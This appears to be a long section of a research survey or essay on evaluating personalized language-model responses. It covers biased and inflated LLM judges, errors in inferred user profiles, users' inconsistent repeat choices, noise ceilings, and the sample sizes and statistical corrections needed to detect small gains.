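The adapted model has an advantage on this metric because it is given the profile that the judge grades against, and the baseline isn't. If the profile says that the user is a vegetarian and the prompt asks for dinner ideas, the baseline can satisfy the judge only by luck. This advantage is fair if the user cares whether responses fit the profile, but the swapped-profile test can't show whether they do. If the model is given a stranger's profile while the judge still grades against the user's own, the score will nearly always fall. The test will count the whole drop as user-specific, even though the drop shows only that the model followed the profile it was given.

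### Mentioning a profile, following it and pleasing the user

A single fit score can mix up three things: whether the response mentions the profile, whether it follows the profile, and whether the user prefers it to a generic response.

One of RealPref's synthetic users finds gym workouts monotonous, prefers spontaneous activity such as dancing at community events, and asks for ways to stay active. A response could open with "Since you find the gym boring" and then set out a weightlifting schedule, which mentions the preference but doesn't follow it. Another could follow the preference without mentioning it, by listing local dance nights. A real person with this profile might like neither response, perhaps because they already know about those dance nights and wanted a new idea.

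Guo and colleagues score the first two separately. Their "awareness" score measures whether a response mentions the preference, on the assumption that a model aware of a preference will mention it. Their "alignment" score measures whether the content respects the preference. Its criteria depend on the type of preference, because a dislike rules out only one thing and an exclusive preference allows only one. The third score, "answer quality", covers how helpful the response is, but it is still the judge's opinion, since the users are synthetic and can't be asked whether they like the response.

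The awareness score penalizes unobtrusive personalization, such as the plain list of dance nights. It is also easy to game. One method that Guo and colleagues test shows the model three example responses that mention the user's preferences, so some of any rise in the score may come from copied phrasing.

Using a profile can also make a response worse. Li and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie* and *Tamako Market*, although accuracy mattered far more for that question.

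### When the writer and the judge share a faulty profile

A judge can't detect a mistake in a profile if it has no other information about the user. In many systems, a language model infers the profile from past conversations, the adapted model uses it to write responses, and the judge grades the responses against it. If the profile is wrong, a response that follows it faithfully still gets a top rating, even if it doesn't suit the user.

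*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* measured how often models get facts about users wrong. Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts about 77 users from their conversations. Of these users, 47 came from WildChat, a public collection of real chat logs, and the rest came from three synthetic datasets. Three annotators checked all 1,983 facts against the conversations. The share of problematic facts was about 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones, so tests on synthetic users understate the problem.

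The annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 of the facts, presumably counting any fact that at least one of them questioned. GPT-5.4 sorted these by cause. In 54% of cases, the model had overgeneralized, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 20% lacked evidence, and in 16% the model mistook details of a task for facts about the user. It credited one user with five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter.

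A hypothetical calculation shows how much wrong facts in a profile can inflate the measured gain. Suppose that 58% of the facts in the profiles are right, the annotators' acceptance rate in one batch of 250. A response that follows a correct fact is one point better for the user than a generic response, and one that follows a wrong fact is one point worse. A judge that treats every fact as correct records a gain of 1.00 every time. The users' average gain is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so 84% of the measured gain is false.

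Switching to another judge doesn't fix problems with the profile if both judges read the same one. Li and colleagues used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to infer profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky, write training data from them and judge the results. Rescoring the responses with a model from a different family hardly changed the ranking of the tested models (a rank correlation of 0.945). A quirk of the first judge therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, but both judges relied on the same profiles.

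Those profiles were fairly faithful to the posts. In an audit of 50 of them, another language model found support for 88% of the claims. But the extraction prompt allowed "reasonable assumptions", and one of its examples infers a love of photography from a post about taking 5,252 photos in a night. The questions came from URS Bench and the profiles from Bluesky, so no profile described the person who had asked the question.

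A developer can avoid this circularity by checking the profile against something the user wrote. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this for *HyperTrace*, a method that keeps several competing guesses about what a user wants. A judge compared the inferred profiles with users' own survey answers and scored them from 0 to 5 for coverage, contradictions, specificity and consistency. Among 50 PRISM users, HyperTrace's profiles scored 4.19 and predicted 61% of the users' later choices, the best result on both measures. One rival method's profiles scored 3.94 and predicted 50%, while another's scored 3.91 and predicted 54%. The two measures are therefore related, but a small difference in profile score doesn't reliably show which profile predicts better.

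### What people thought of the personalized responses

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared personalized responses with generic ones, using only facts that most annotators considered relevant to the prompt. Five language models each wrote both versions. Annotators saw the two side by side, without knowing which was which, and gave a rating for each fact. A rating of 1 meant a strong preference for the generic response, 3 no preference, and 5 a strong preference for the personalized one. The study collected 1,101 ratings.

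The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized responses to be either worse than the generic ones or tied with them. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favor of personalization. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, and those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below 3.

The study's design probably favored the personalized responses. It asked annotators which response they preferred given a particular fact about the user, which draws attention to whether the response used that fact. And in a real system, a language model would choose the facts. The annotators marked about 20% of facts as relevant to a prompt, while the five models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the facts each model selected were ones most annotators considered irrelevant.

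The same five models also acted as judges of the responses, and all of them were more generous than the annotators:

| Who rated the responses | Average rating | Apparent gain (rating minus 3) | Correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | +0.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | +0.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | +0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | +0.49 | 0.18 |
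| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | +0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | +1.02 | 0.38 |

A developer who relied on one of these judges would have reported a gain two to six times as large as the one the annotators saw. Llama 3.3 70B had the best correlation, about 0.37 to 0.38, but also inflated its ratings the most. This is possible because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so a judge can put responses in a sensible order and still overrate nearly all of them.

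The correlations are less damning than they look, because the annotators often disagreed among themselves. Their ratings had an average correlation of only r = 0.325 with each other. If a fourth annotator were like the other three, their ratings would correlate with the average of those three at roughly

3r / √(3 + 6r) = 0.44

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not far below this, so they order the responses almost as well as another person might. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 do much worse. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the inflated averages, though, because random disagreement would not push every judge's ratings upward.

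All of these are third-person ratings. WildChat's users are anonymous, and the researchers could only group conversations by internet address, so they couldn't ask the users what they thought. The study therefore shows that LLM judges are more generous than outside readers, but not how either compares with the users themselves, who might value a reference that seems pointless to a stranger or dislike one that seems harmless.

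### Judges that reward explicit mentions

Some of the inflation comes from judges that reward visible personalization. The researchers had GPT-5.4 identify the responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". They compared each judge's average rating for these responses with its average for personalized responses that explicitly mentioned no such fact.

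Several of the open-weight judges gave clearly higher ratings to responses with explicit mentions than to those without. The annotators' average ratings for the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 rated responses with mentions 0.07 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.39 points lower. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as length, but the annotators and the judges rated the same texts. Something in the responses with mentions therefore raised the ratings from some judges but not from the annotators.

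Explicit mentions don't account for all the inflation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't rate responses higher for containing them, but their average ratings were still 0.35 and 0.25 points above the annotators'. A developer who removed every mention before judging would probably still overestimate the gain.

Among the five models, those that mentioned user facts more often in their own responses also tended to reward mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for this correlation, but five models are very few, and an exact two-sided test gives 0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at one extreme. It explicitly mentioned user facts in only 5% of its responses and was the only model with a statistically significant penalty for such mentions.

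If the pattern holds, using the same model as writer and judge is especially risky, because the judge gives credit for the writer's habits. A judge from another company is safer only if it doesn't share those habits. Visible personalization may also partly explain why judges in the memory study and the MyScholarQA tests favored personalized output far more than users did.

### How often a judge matches the user's own choice

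Testing whether a judge is a good substitute for the user requires comparing its answers with the user's own choices, rather than with those of outside annotators. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave four language models a person's profile and two options, and asked which option the person had chosen. On the PRISM dataset, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time.

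With all the profile features, which include demographic details, GPT-4 matched 720 of 991 choices (73%). With only the person's religion, which the researchers considered the least informative feature, it matched 723 of 995 (also 73%), so the rest of the profile added nothing. The researchers think this is because the two responses in a PRISM pair often differ so much in quality that the better one is obvious. If so, GPT-4's 73% mostly reflects its ability to recognize a good response.

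Li and colleagues found a similar insensitivity when they had a language model label training data for a PRISM task twice, once with profiles based on Bluesky posts and once with synthetic profiles. 87% of the labels were the same. They attribute this to the format, which reduced both kinds of profile to a few categories. But it could also mean that the model's choices depended mainly on the responses.

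The profile mattered more on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that Americans had answered, where neither answer is better written than the other. GPT-4 matched 63% of people's answers when given all the profile features, 61% when given three important ones, and 59% when given only religion.

People did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same information. For 300 of the OpinionQA questions, three crowdworkers each read the profile and guessed the person's answer. Their majority vote was right 190 times, compared with 187 for GPT-4. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "persona sparsity", meaning that profiles often contain nothing relevant to the question. For example, a judge can infer little about what somebody likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

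This result also limits what outside annotators can establish about personalized responses, because a judge could agree perfectly with the annotators and still be wrong about what users want. Survey opinions differ from preferences between chatbot responses, and richer profiles should help. But GPT-5.2 had 58% agreement with users in the memory study, so better models and richer information have not solved the problem.

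### Why some studies report agreement above 90%

Several papers cite much higher agreement rates to support their judges. Li and colleagues collected 419 judgments from nine computer science students who compared responses to URS Bench questions. Their LLM judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90.1% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* reports 97.5% agreement.

These figures don't contradict the lower ones, because the people in these studies had the different task of checking responses against a text they were given. The students read a profile and picked the response that was "more personalized and useful" for that person, so the question combined fit with usefulness, and the students never said what they would want for themselves. The annotators in *Personalized RewardBench* rated how well each response met a rubric.

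The pairs were also easy to tell apart. *Personalized RewardBench* contrasts responses that follow a rubric with ones that avoid it, and many of the URS Bench pairs probably differed clearly, since the students judged output from models before and after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues noticed a related problem in their multiple-choice questions. For the user who dislikes the gym, three of the four options are structured workouts and the fourth is a dance event, so a model can guess the answer by picking the odd one out.

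In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, GPT-4 scored 94.6% on Personal Reddit, where one option reflects a trait of the person and the other doesn't. The researchers compare this to textual entailment, or deciding whether one statement follows from another. If a profile says that someone enjoys the outdoors, a judge needs no insight into the person to choose "I love hiking" over "I prefer watching movies indoors". GPT-4 scored far lower when it had to predict what people had actually chosen.

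A small study suggests that personalizing a task can lower agreement between raters even when they judge on somebody else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) examined "vibe-testing", or judging a model by trying it on one's own tasks. They had a language model rewrite coding problems to suit a described user, such as a beginner. LLM judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view, and six graduate students checked a sample of the judgments. On the original problems, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89%. On the personalized versions, they agreed with each other 40% of the time and with the LLM judges 50%, while the LLM judges agreed with each other every time.

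The judges agreed perfectly partly because the researchers had picked comparisons on which at least two of the three judges agreed. The check also included only eight to ten personalized comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Itzhak and colleagues rightly call this part of the check inconclusive, but their main result depends on the judges' verdicts about personalized problems. For the described beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalized versions. Without better human data, we don't know whether human judgments would show the same reversal.

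The following table sets out the agreement figures by what the judge had to match:

| What the judge had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Annotators' ratings of fit to a rubric, on pairs written to follow or avoid it | 97.5% |
| A trait of the person that one option reflects (Personal Reddit) | 94.6% |
| Students' choice of the more personalized and useful response for a profile (URS Bench) | 90.1% |
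| Students' choice for a described programmer, original problems | 89.5% |
| Students' choice for a described programmer, personalized problems | 50.0% |
| Users' own choices between responses (PRISM) | 72.8% |
| People's own answers to survey questions (OpinionQA) | 63.5% |
| People's own responses to upsetting news stories (Empathetic Conversations) | 59.1% |

The rows involve different models, and the students could also choose a tie, so small differences between rows don't matter. But all three figures for people's own choices are well below the top four. High agreement on how well a response fits a text is therefore no evidence that a judge can predict what a user will like.

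Judges can understate the difference between two responses as well as inflate it, even when they agree closely with annotators on which response is better. In *Personalized RewardBench*, annotators gave the rubric-following responses an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others 0.12, a gap of 0.85. The judge almost never contradicted the annotators on which response was better, but its averages were 0.86 and 0.39, a gap of 0.47, or 55% of the annotators' gap.

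Agreement between several judges is even weaker evidence, because models can share the same bias. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* shows this with 3,969 relevance decisions, a much larger sample than the vibe-testing study's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.60 between language models, 0.43 between annotators and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A developer who checked one model against another would have concluded that the models' decisions were more reliable than the annotators', even though all the models selected too many facts.

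### Attempts to make judges more reliable

Since profiles are often uninformative, a judge might do better if it could indicate uncertainty. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and counted ratings of at least 80 as confident. Confident answers were right 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA, compared with 70% and 60% for the other answers. Offering a tie option worked less well because the models rarely used it.

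A confidence threshold has two drawbacks. It leaves few cases to measure, since GPT-4 was confident about only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the OpinionQA questions. The judge's confidence also need not come from knowing the user. When GPT-4 knew only a person's religion, it was still confident about 92 PRISM pairs, compared with 120 with the full profile, and was right on 88% of the 92. The threshold there seems to select pairs in which one response is plainly better for everybody, which reveal little about personalization. On OpinionQA, removing the other features cut the number of confident answers from 480 to 10, as should happen when confidence depends on knowing the user. Developers can run the same check by removing most of the profile and seeing whether the judge becomes less confident.

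The method also depends on the model. GPT-3.5's confident answers on OpinionQA were no more accurate than its others.

A rubric can help much more if it reflects what the user wanted. The user's own rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* by more than 20 points. But a rubric that a model infers from a profile can repeat the profile's mistakes, and a judge that uses it will again miss them.

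An easier improvement is to report mentions, alignment and quality as separate scores, as Guo and colleagues do. Readers can then see whether a gain consists mostly of mentions. Separate scores don't make the judge's opinion of quality more accurate, but they prevent explicit mentions from raising the other scores by definition.

Training a judge on human data has given disappointing results so far. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* trained several small reward models on its annotators' ratings. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, no better than the stronger judges achieved without this training. The training data came from three annotators who often disagreed, so this isn't a strong test of the idea. *Personalized RewardBench* trained larger reward models on Chatbot Arena users' choices, and they picked the rubric-following response only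 49% to 68% of the time. The rubrics were based on a different source, so some of the failure may come from the mismatch.

Training has worked better for checking the information that goes into a response. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* trained a small classifier to detect facts that the conversations didn't support. It caught 93% of them and was right about 75% of facts overall. GPT-5.4, with a prompt that warned it about common errors, caught 97% but wrongly flagged so many supported facts that its overall accuracy was 59%. In a trial with 250 facts, sending the ones that the classifier flagged back for revision raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

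They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to select relevant facts. Training raised the share of its selections that annotators agreed with from 27% to 61%, but the trained model missed about a third of the facts they considered relevant. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, the untrained model selected the fact that the user was creative. The trained model responded that a basic definition should stay the same for everyone.

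## How large a gain must be to stand out from noise

Users don't always make the same choice when they judge the same pair of responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which people compared answers written with and without their memories, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 73.9% where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict a user's choices and makes real gains look smaller than they are. Small test sets add random error, which can easily exceed the few points that most methods gain on real users.

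### The highest accuracy a model could reach

Suppose that a user has a usual favorite in each pair and picks it with probability q every time. Two choices match if the user picks the favorite both times or neither time:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If repeat choices agree 68% of the time, the probability q that a user picks their usual favorite is 0.80, because 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. A perfect model would always predict the usual favorite, so it would be right 80% of the time. This ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a repeat test compares two noisy choices, while a perfect model's prediction adds no noise.

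In practice, q will vary between pairs. At the other extreme, a user might be completely consistent on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the remaining 64%. Agreement would again be 68% (36% plus half of 64%), but a perfect model would now also be right only 68% of the time. To see that these are the two limits, let d = 2q − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. Then

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

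ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

The average of d is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average, so the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

| First preference | Same choice on repeat | 95% interval | Ceiling if q varies as much as possible | Ceiling if q is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 74% | 85% |
| Slight | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 59% | 71% |
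| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 68% | 80% |

The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% agreement rate. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests, because 73.9% is the ceiling only in the extreme case where q varies as much as possible. If q is constant, the ceiling is 85%. Always guessing that the user preferred the answer without memories gives 55%, so the reward model closed between 60% and 94% of the gap between that guess and a perfect model.

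With only 46 repeats of strong preferences, the ceiling could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this range treats the repeats as independent when they came from ten people. The reward model's 72.8% also has a margin of error of about five points, so we can't tell from these data whether the model is close to its limit.

The retest may also understate how predictable the users were. A second answer of "about the same" apparently counted as a mismatch, although it isn't a reversal, and some people may really have changed their minds in three days. Users who remembered their first choice would make the retest overstate predictability, but probably only slightly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and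 participants failed to notice 91% of the time. That text had nothing to do with them, though, and users may remember answers to their own questions better.

Neuroscientists call a limit of this kind a noise ceiling. They often calculate it from differences between people, as in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), where every model made the same prediction for all participants who saw the same faces. A personalized model can exceed this ceiling by learning how people differ, but not the ceiling set by each person's own inconsistency.

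### Other evidence from repeated judgments

The 68% figure doesn't carry over to other datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier studies that reported 76% agreement with the collected preferences on summaries and 73% between annotators on general instructions. People presumably agree with themselves at least as often as with others, so retest agreement on those tasks is probably higher than in the memory study. That study also used pairs selected because the memories made the two answers differ, and a random sample of pairs might give a different rate.

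Dong and colleagues assume a 90% limit for human consistency, which they base on Cronbach's alpha rather than on retesting people. Alpha is a reliability coefficient, and survey researchers consider values of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable. An alpha of 0.9 doesn't mean that people repeat 90% of their choices, so the paper's estimate of the room for personalization could be too high or too low.

PRISM contains accidental repeats because its users sometimes typed the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different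 occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of those 44 cases reflected no preference, mostly because the content gave people nothing to prefer. They judged that another 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a controversial celebrity was balanced or evasive. A rating may also depend on which other responses were on the screen, so not every difference is an error. Still, a personalized reward model trained on PRISM learns from these ratings, and more data about a user won't reveal a preference that the user doesn't have.

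Most other repeat checks are tiny. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated images again after six months, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across eight concealed repeats, the single annotator in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) gave the same score on 54.2% of ratings and came within one point on 86.1%. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) calls its rater's consistency high because five of six repeated scores matched, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 44% to 97%.

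A better check would repeat a few pairs for every participant, after a delay and with the two responses swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design to check judgments of how similar two responses were. It also included pairs of identical responses, which annotators gave the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. Identical pairs help separate inattentive annotators from those who are attentive but undecided.

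### How inconsistent choices hide a gain

Inconsistent users can make a personalization gain look too small. Let p be the share of pairs on which a model predicts the user's usual favorite. The model's prediction matches the recorded choice if both are the favorite or neither is:

measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

When a developer subtracts the baseline's accuracy, the first term cancels:

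measured gain = (2q − 1) × true gain

At q = 0.80 the factor is 0.6, so a true gain of five points appears as three. Win rates shrink toward 50% in the same way. If the adapted model's response is the usual favorite in 60% of pairs, that model wins only 56% of comparisons.

A developer could divide the measured gain by 0.6 to estimate the true gain, but this also divides the standard error (the typical size of the random error) by 0.6, so a gain that was indistinguishable from zero remains so. The correction also assumes that q is the same for all pairs. If q varies, each pair counts in proportion to 2q − 1, and pairs on which the user has no preference contribute nothing on average. This weighting is sensible because matching the user's choices on those pairs wouldn't help anyone.

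Simulated users with a fixed reward function never contradict themselves, so q = 1 and the measured gain equals the true gain. A true gain of five points would measure as five on these users but three on people like those in the memory study. Inconsistent answers explain only part of the difference in measured gains between simulated and real users. At q = 0.80, the 37-point gain on P-SOUPS would shrink to 22 points, still far more than the four points on the Reddit summaries.

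LLM judges that play the user contradict themselves. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on where to place an advertisement in a response, and even the most stable ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places. *The Missing Coefficients* excludes such order-dependent verdicts, which occurred on 16.5% to 36.3% of inputs. The remaining verdicts changed little when the researchers repeated the judging 13 hours later. But excluding the order-dependent pairs overstates the gain, just as dropping ties does.

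Averages can be very stable even when individual choices are not. When Ai and colleagues split their human data into random halves, the estimated preferences for the four advertisement positions had a reliability of about 0.97. They point out that this figure is not a ceiling on performance. Treating it as one would greatly overestimate how well a model could predict single choices.

Noise in the training data is different because it makes the model itself worse, though accuracy may barely fall. Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average margin by which the preferred response outscored the other fell by half once about 16% of labels were wrong (33% for a larger model). When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, quality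 improved less as more labels were reversed, even though each model's own scores kept rising.

Deliberately corrupted labels can also serve as a control. If a developer flips each of a user's labels with 50% probability, the labels no longer contain any information about the user, so any remaining gain must come from something else. *T-POP* (2025), which adapts responses during use from a person's pairwise choices, reports that performance declined sharply only beyond 50% noise. The paper presents this as robustness, but if the flips were independent, it could also mean that much of the method's gain doesn't depend on the user's choices.

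### How many test pairs a developer needs

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 test pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 10 points, so the 95% interval for one user runs from about 50% to 90%. Twenty pairs are therefore too few to show whether a particular user gained or lost a few points.

Random error of this size can easily look like personal taste. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Arena users and compared these rankings with the ranking for all users. With the Bradley-Terry method, the average correlation was only 0.04, and they conclude that most users' preferences differ fundamentally from the overall ranking. But each user asked about 59 questions on average, so each model appeared roughly six times per user, which gives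 its win rate a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Rankings based on so little data would correlate weakly with the overall ranking even if everyone had the same tastes. The Elo method, which adjusts ratings gradually after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43 on the same votes. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement came from the estimation method.

Averaging over many users reduces the error, and so does testing both models on the same pairs. Only the pairs on which exactly one model is right then matter. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs the adapted model alone is right on 115 and the baseline alone is right on 85. The gain is three points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

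z = (115 − 85) / √(115 + 85) = 2.1

A z value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the developer had ignored the pairing and compared accuracies of 73% and 70% as if they came from separate tests, z would be only 1.5.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a test. To detect a gain δ 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

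n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference per pair) / δ²

For right-or-wrong predictions, the variance is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, minus δ². If that share is a fifth, detecting a three-point gain requires about 1,700 pairs. If it is a tenth, the required number falls by about half, so a developer should estimate the share in a pilot study. Miller's example requires 969 questions for a three-point difference because it assumes graded scores, which vary less.

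| Measured gain to detect | Independent pairs needed | Pairs needed at 20 per user, correlation 0.05 | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 290 | 15 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,200 | 60 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,400 | 170 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,600 | 380 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 30,600 | 1,530 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. This makes the user-specific part hard to measure, because it is often only a fraction of the total. If one point of a three-point gain is specific to the user, detecting that point with a swapped-profile test takes about nine times as many pairs as detecting the whole gain. Inconsistent users raise the number further. At q = 0.80, a true gain of three points is measured as only 1.8 points, and detecting it takes about 4,800 independent pairs.

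### Why 20 pairs from one user count as about ten

The larger numbers in the table allow for the fact that one user's pairs are not independent. If a method has learned Ana's tastes well and Ben's badly, it will tend to beat the baseline on Ana's pairs and lose on Ben's. With m pairs per user and a correlation of ρ between the gains on any two of them, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

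1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each user's 20 pairs carry about as much information as ten independent pairs. Collecting 100 pairs per user would raise this only to about 17, and no number of pairs could raise it above 20. Recruiting more users is therefore much more effective than asking the same users more questions.

When a benchmark's questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, ignoring the groups can seriously understate the standard error. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three such benchmarks. Taking the groups into account made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large.

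A simple remedy is to resample by user. The developer draws users at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeps each user's pairs together, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of users, because it asks each question in several paraphrases. If many users judge the same prompts, a developer should account for grouping by prompt as well as by user. The free software *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered errors, so this takes little work.

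Whether to resample users depends on whether the claim is only about the users tested or also about other people. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for questions, separating accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough pairs from each person, a test with 19 people can show that a method helped those 19, but showing that the method would help other people requires more users.

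The gains on real users' choices look less certain by this standard. The method by Xu and colleagues gained 2.7 to 2.9 points in tests on 19 Chatbot Arena users. Under the assumptions in the table, a test on 19 users can't reliably detect a gain below about six points, however many pairs each user supplies. Cai and colleagues' gain of 0.9 points on PRISM comes from 1,287 users. If each supplied 15 test pairs, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the gain would be barely significant. The gain of 0.5 points with the older reward model would not be significant. These estimates are rough because the correlation within users and the share of pairs on which the models differ are unknown for these tests.

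### Errors that more users don't remove

A language model can write a different response each time it gets the same prompt, so one response per prompt is a noisy measure of the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from using a limited set of questions. In a study by Fradkin and colleagues, prediction noise was as large as the gain they hoped to get by choosing the right model for each prompt. Users' predicted satisfaction varied by that much between one model's responses to the same prompt. This is one reason picking a model before seeing its response worked much worse than picking among finished responses.

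Generating several responses per prompt and averaging their scores reduces prediction noise. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. When the score is a human judgment, each extra response also adds work for the user, and adding prompts is usually a better use of that effort.

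Training also adds noise, which an interval based on resampled users does not capture. In the first section's example, two identical training runs of a news model differed by one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should therefore find no difference. The equivalent for personalization is to train the pooled baseline twice and measure the "gain" of one copy over the other. If that comparison regularly produces two points, a two-point gain from personalization can't be distinguished from noise.

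With an LLM judge, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these effects on safety ratings and political texts. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true ones were two to three times as large. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, a nominal 95% interval from one judge and one prompt became less reliable with more data, because it narrowed around that judge's average verdict. At 2,000 comparisons, it contained the average verdict of all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

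Averaging three judges and three prompt wordings roughly halved the standard error on the safety benchmark, but required nine times as many judgments. Averaging makes the result more repeatable, but it doesn't remove a bias the judges share, such as a preference for visible personalization.

### Reporting the best of several results

Developers rarely test only one method. They try different profile formats, training settings and numbers of past choices, and then report the best result. The winner is likely to be a setting that was lucky as well as good, so its measured gain is biased upward. If K settings are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error σ, the expected bias is

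E[highest of K standard normal draws] × σ

The first factor is 0.56 for two settings, 1.42 for eight and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of two points, a developer who tries eight useless settings should expect the best one to show a gain of 2.8 points. Testing all eight on the same pairs means they share some error, which reduces the bias. If half the error variance is shared, the expected false gain falls to 2.0 points.

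Messing calculated this bias for Arena, where Meta had privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before launch. With a median of 163 human votes per model, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 Elo points on average, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% against an identical model. At 3,464 votes per model, the bias falls to 10 points with human voters but is still 41 points with a single LLM judge, because extra votes don't reduce that judge's own errors. Averaging several judges and prompts reduces it to 7 points.

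Selection can also favor the baseline. The memory study tried several prompts and formats for the LLM judges and published reward models it used as baselines, and reported the best result for each, so its estimate of the gain from its own reward model is somewhat conservative. More often, developers try many versions of their own method and run the baseline once, which inflates the gain.

A stricter significance threshold guards against some of this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of settings, so the best of eight has to exceed zero by 2.7 standard errors instead of 2.0. In a test with 170 users and 20 pairs each, the standard error is about 1.1 points under the table's assumptions. A single method chosen in advance would need to gain at least 2.1 points to be significant, and the best of eight would need 2.9. The reported gain is still biased, though, unless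 the developer chooses the setting on one group of users and measures its gain once on another.

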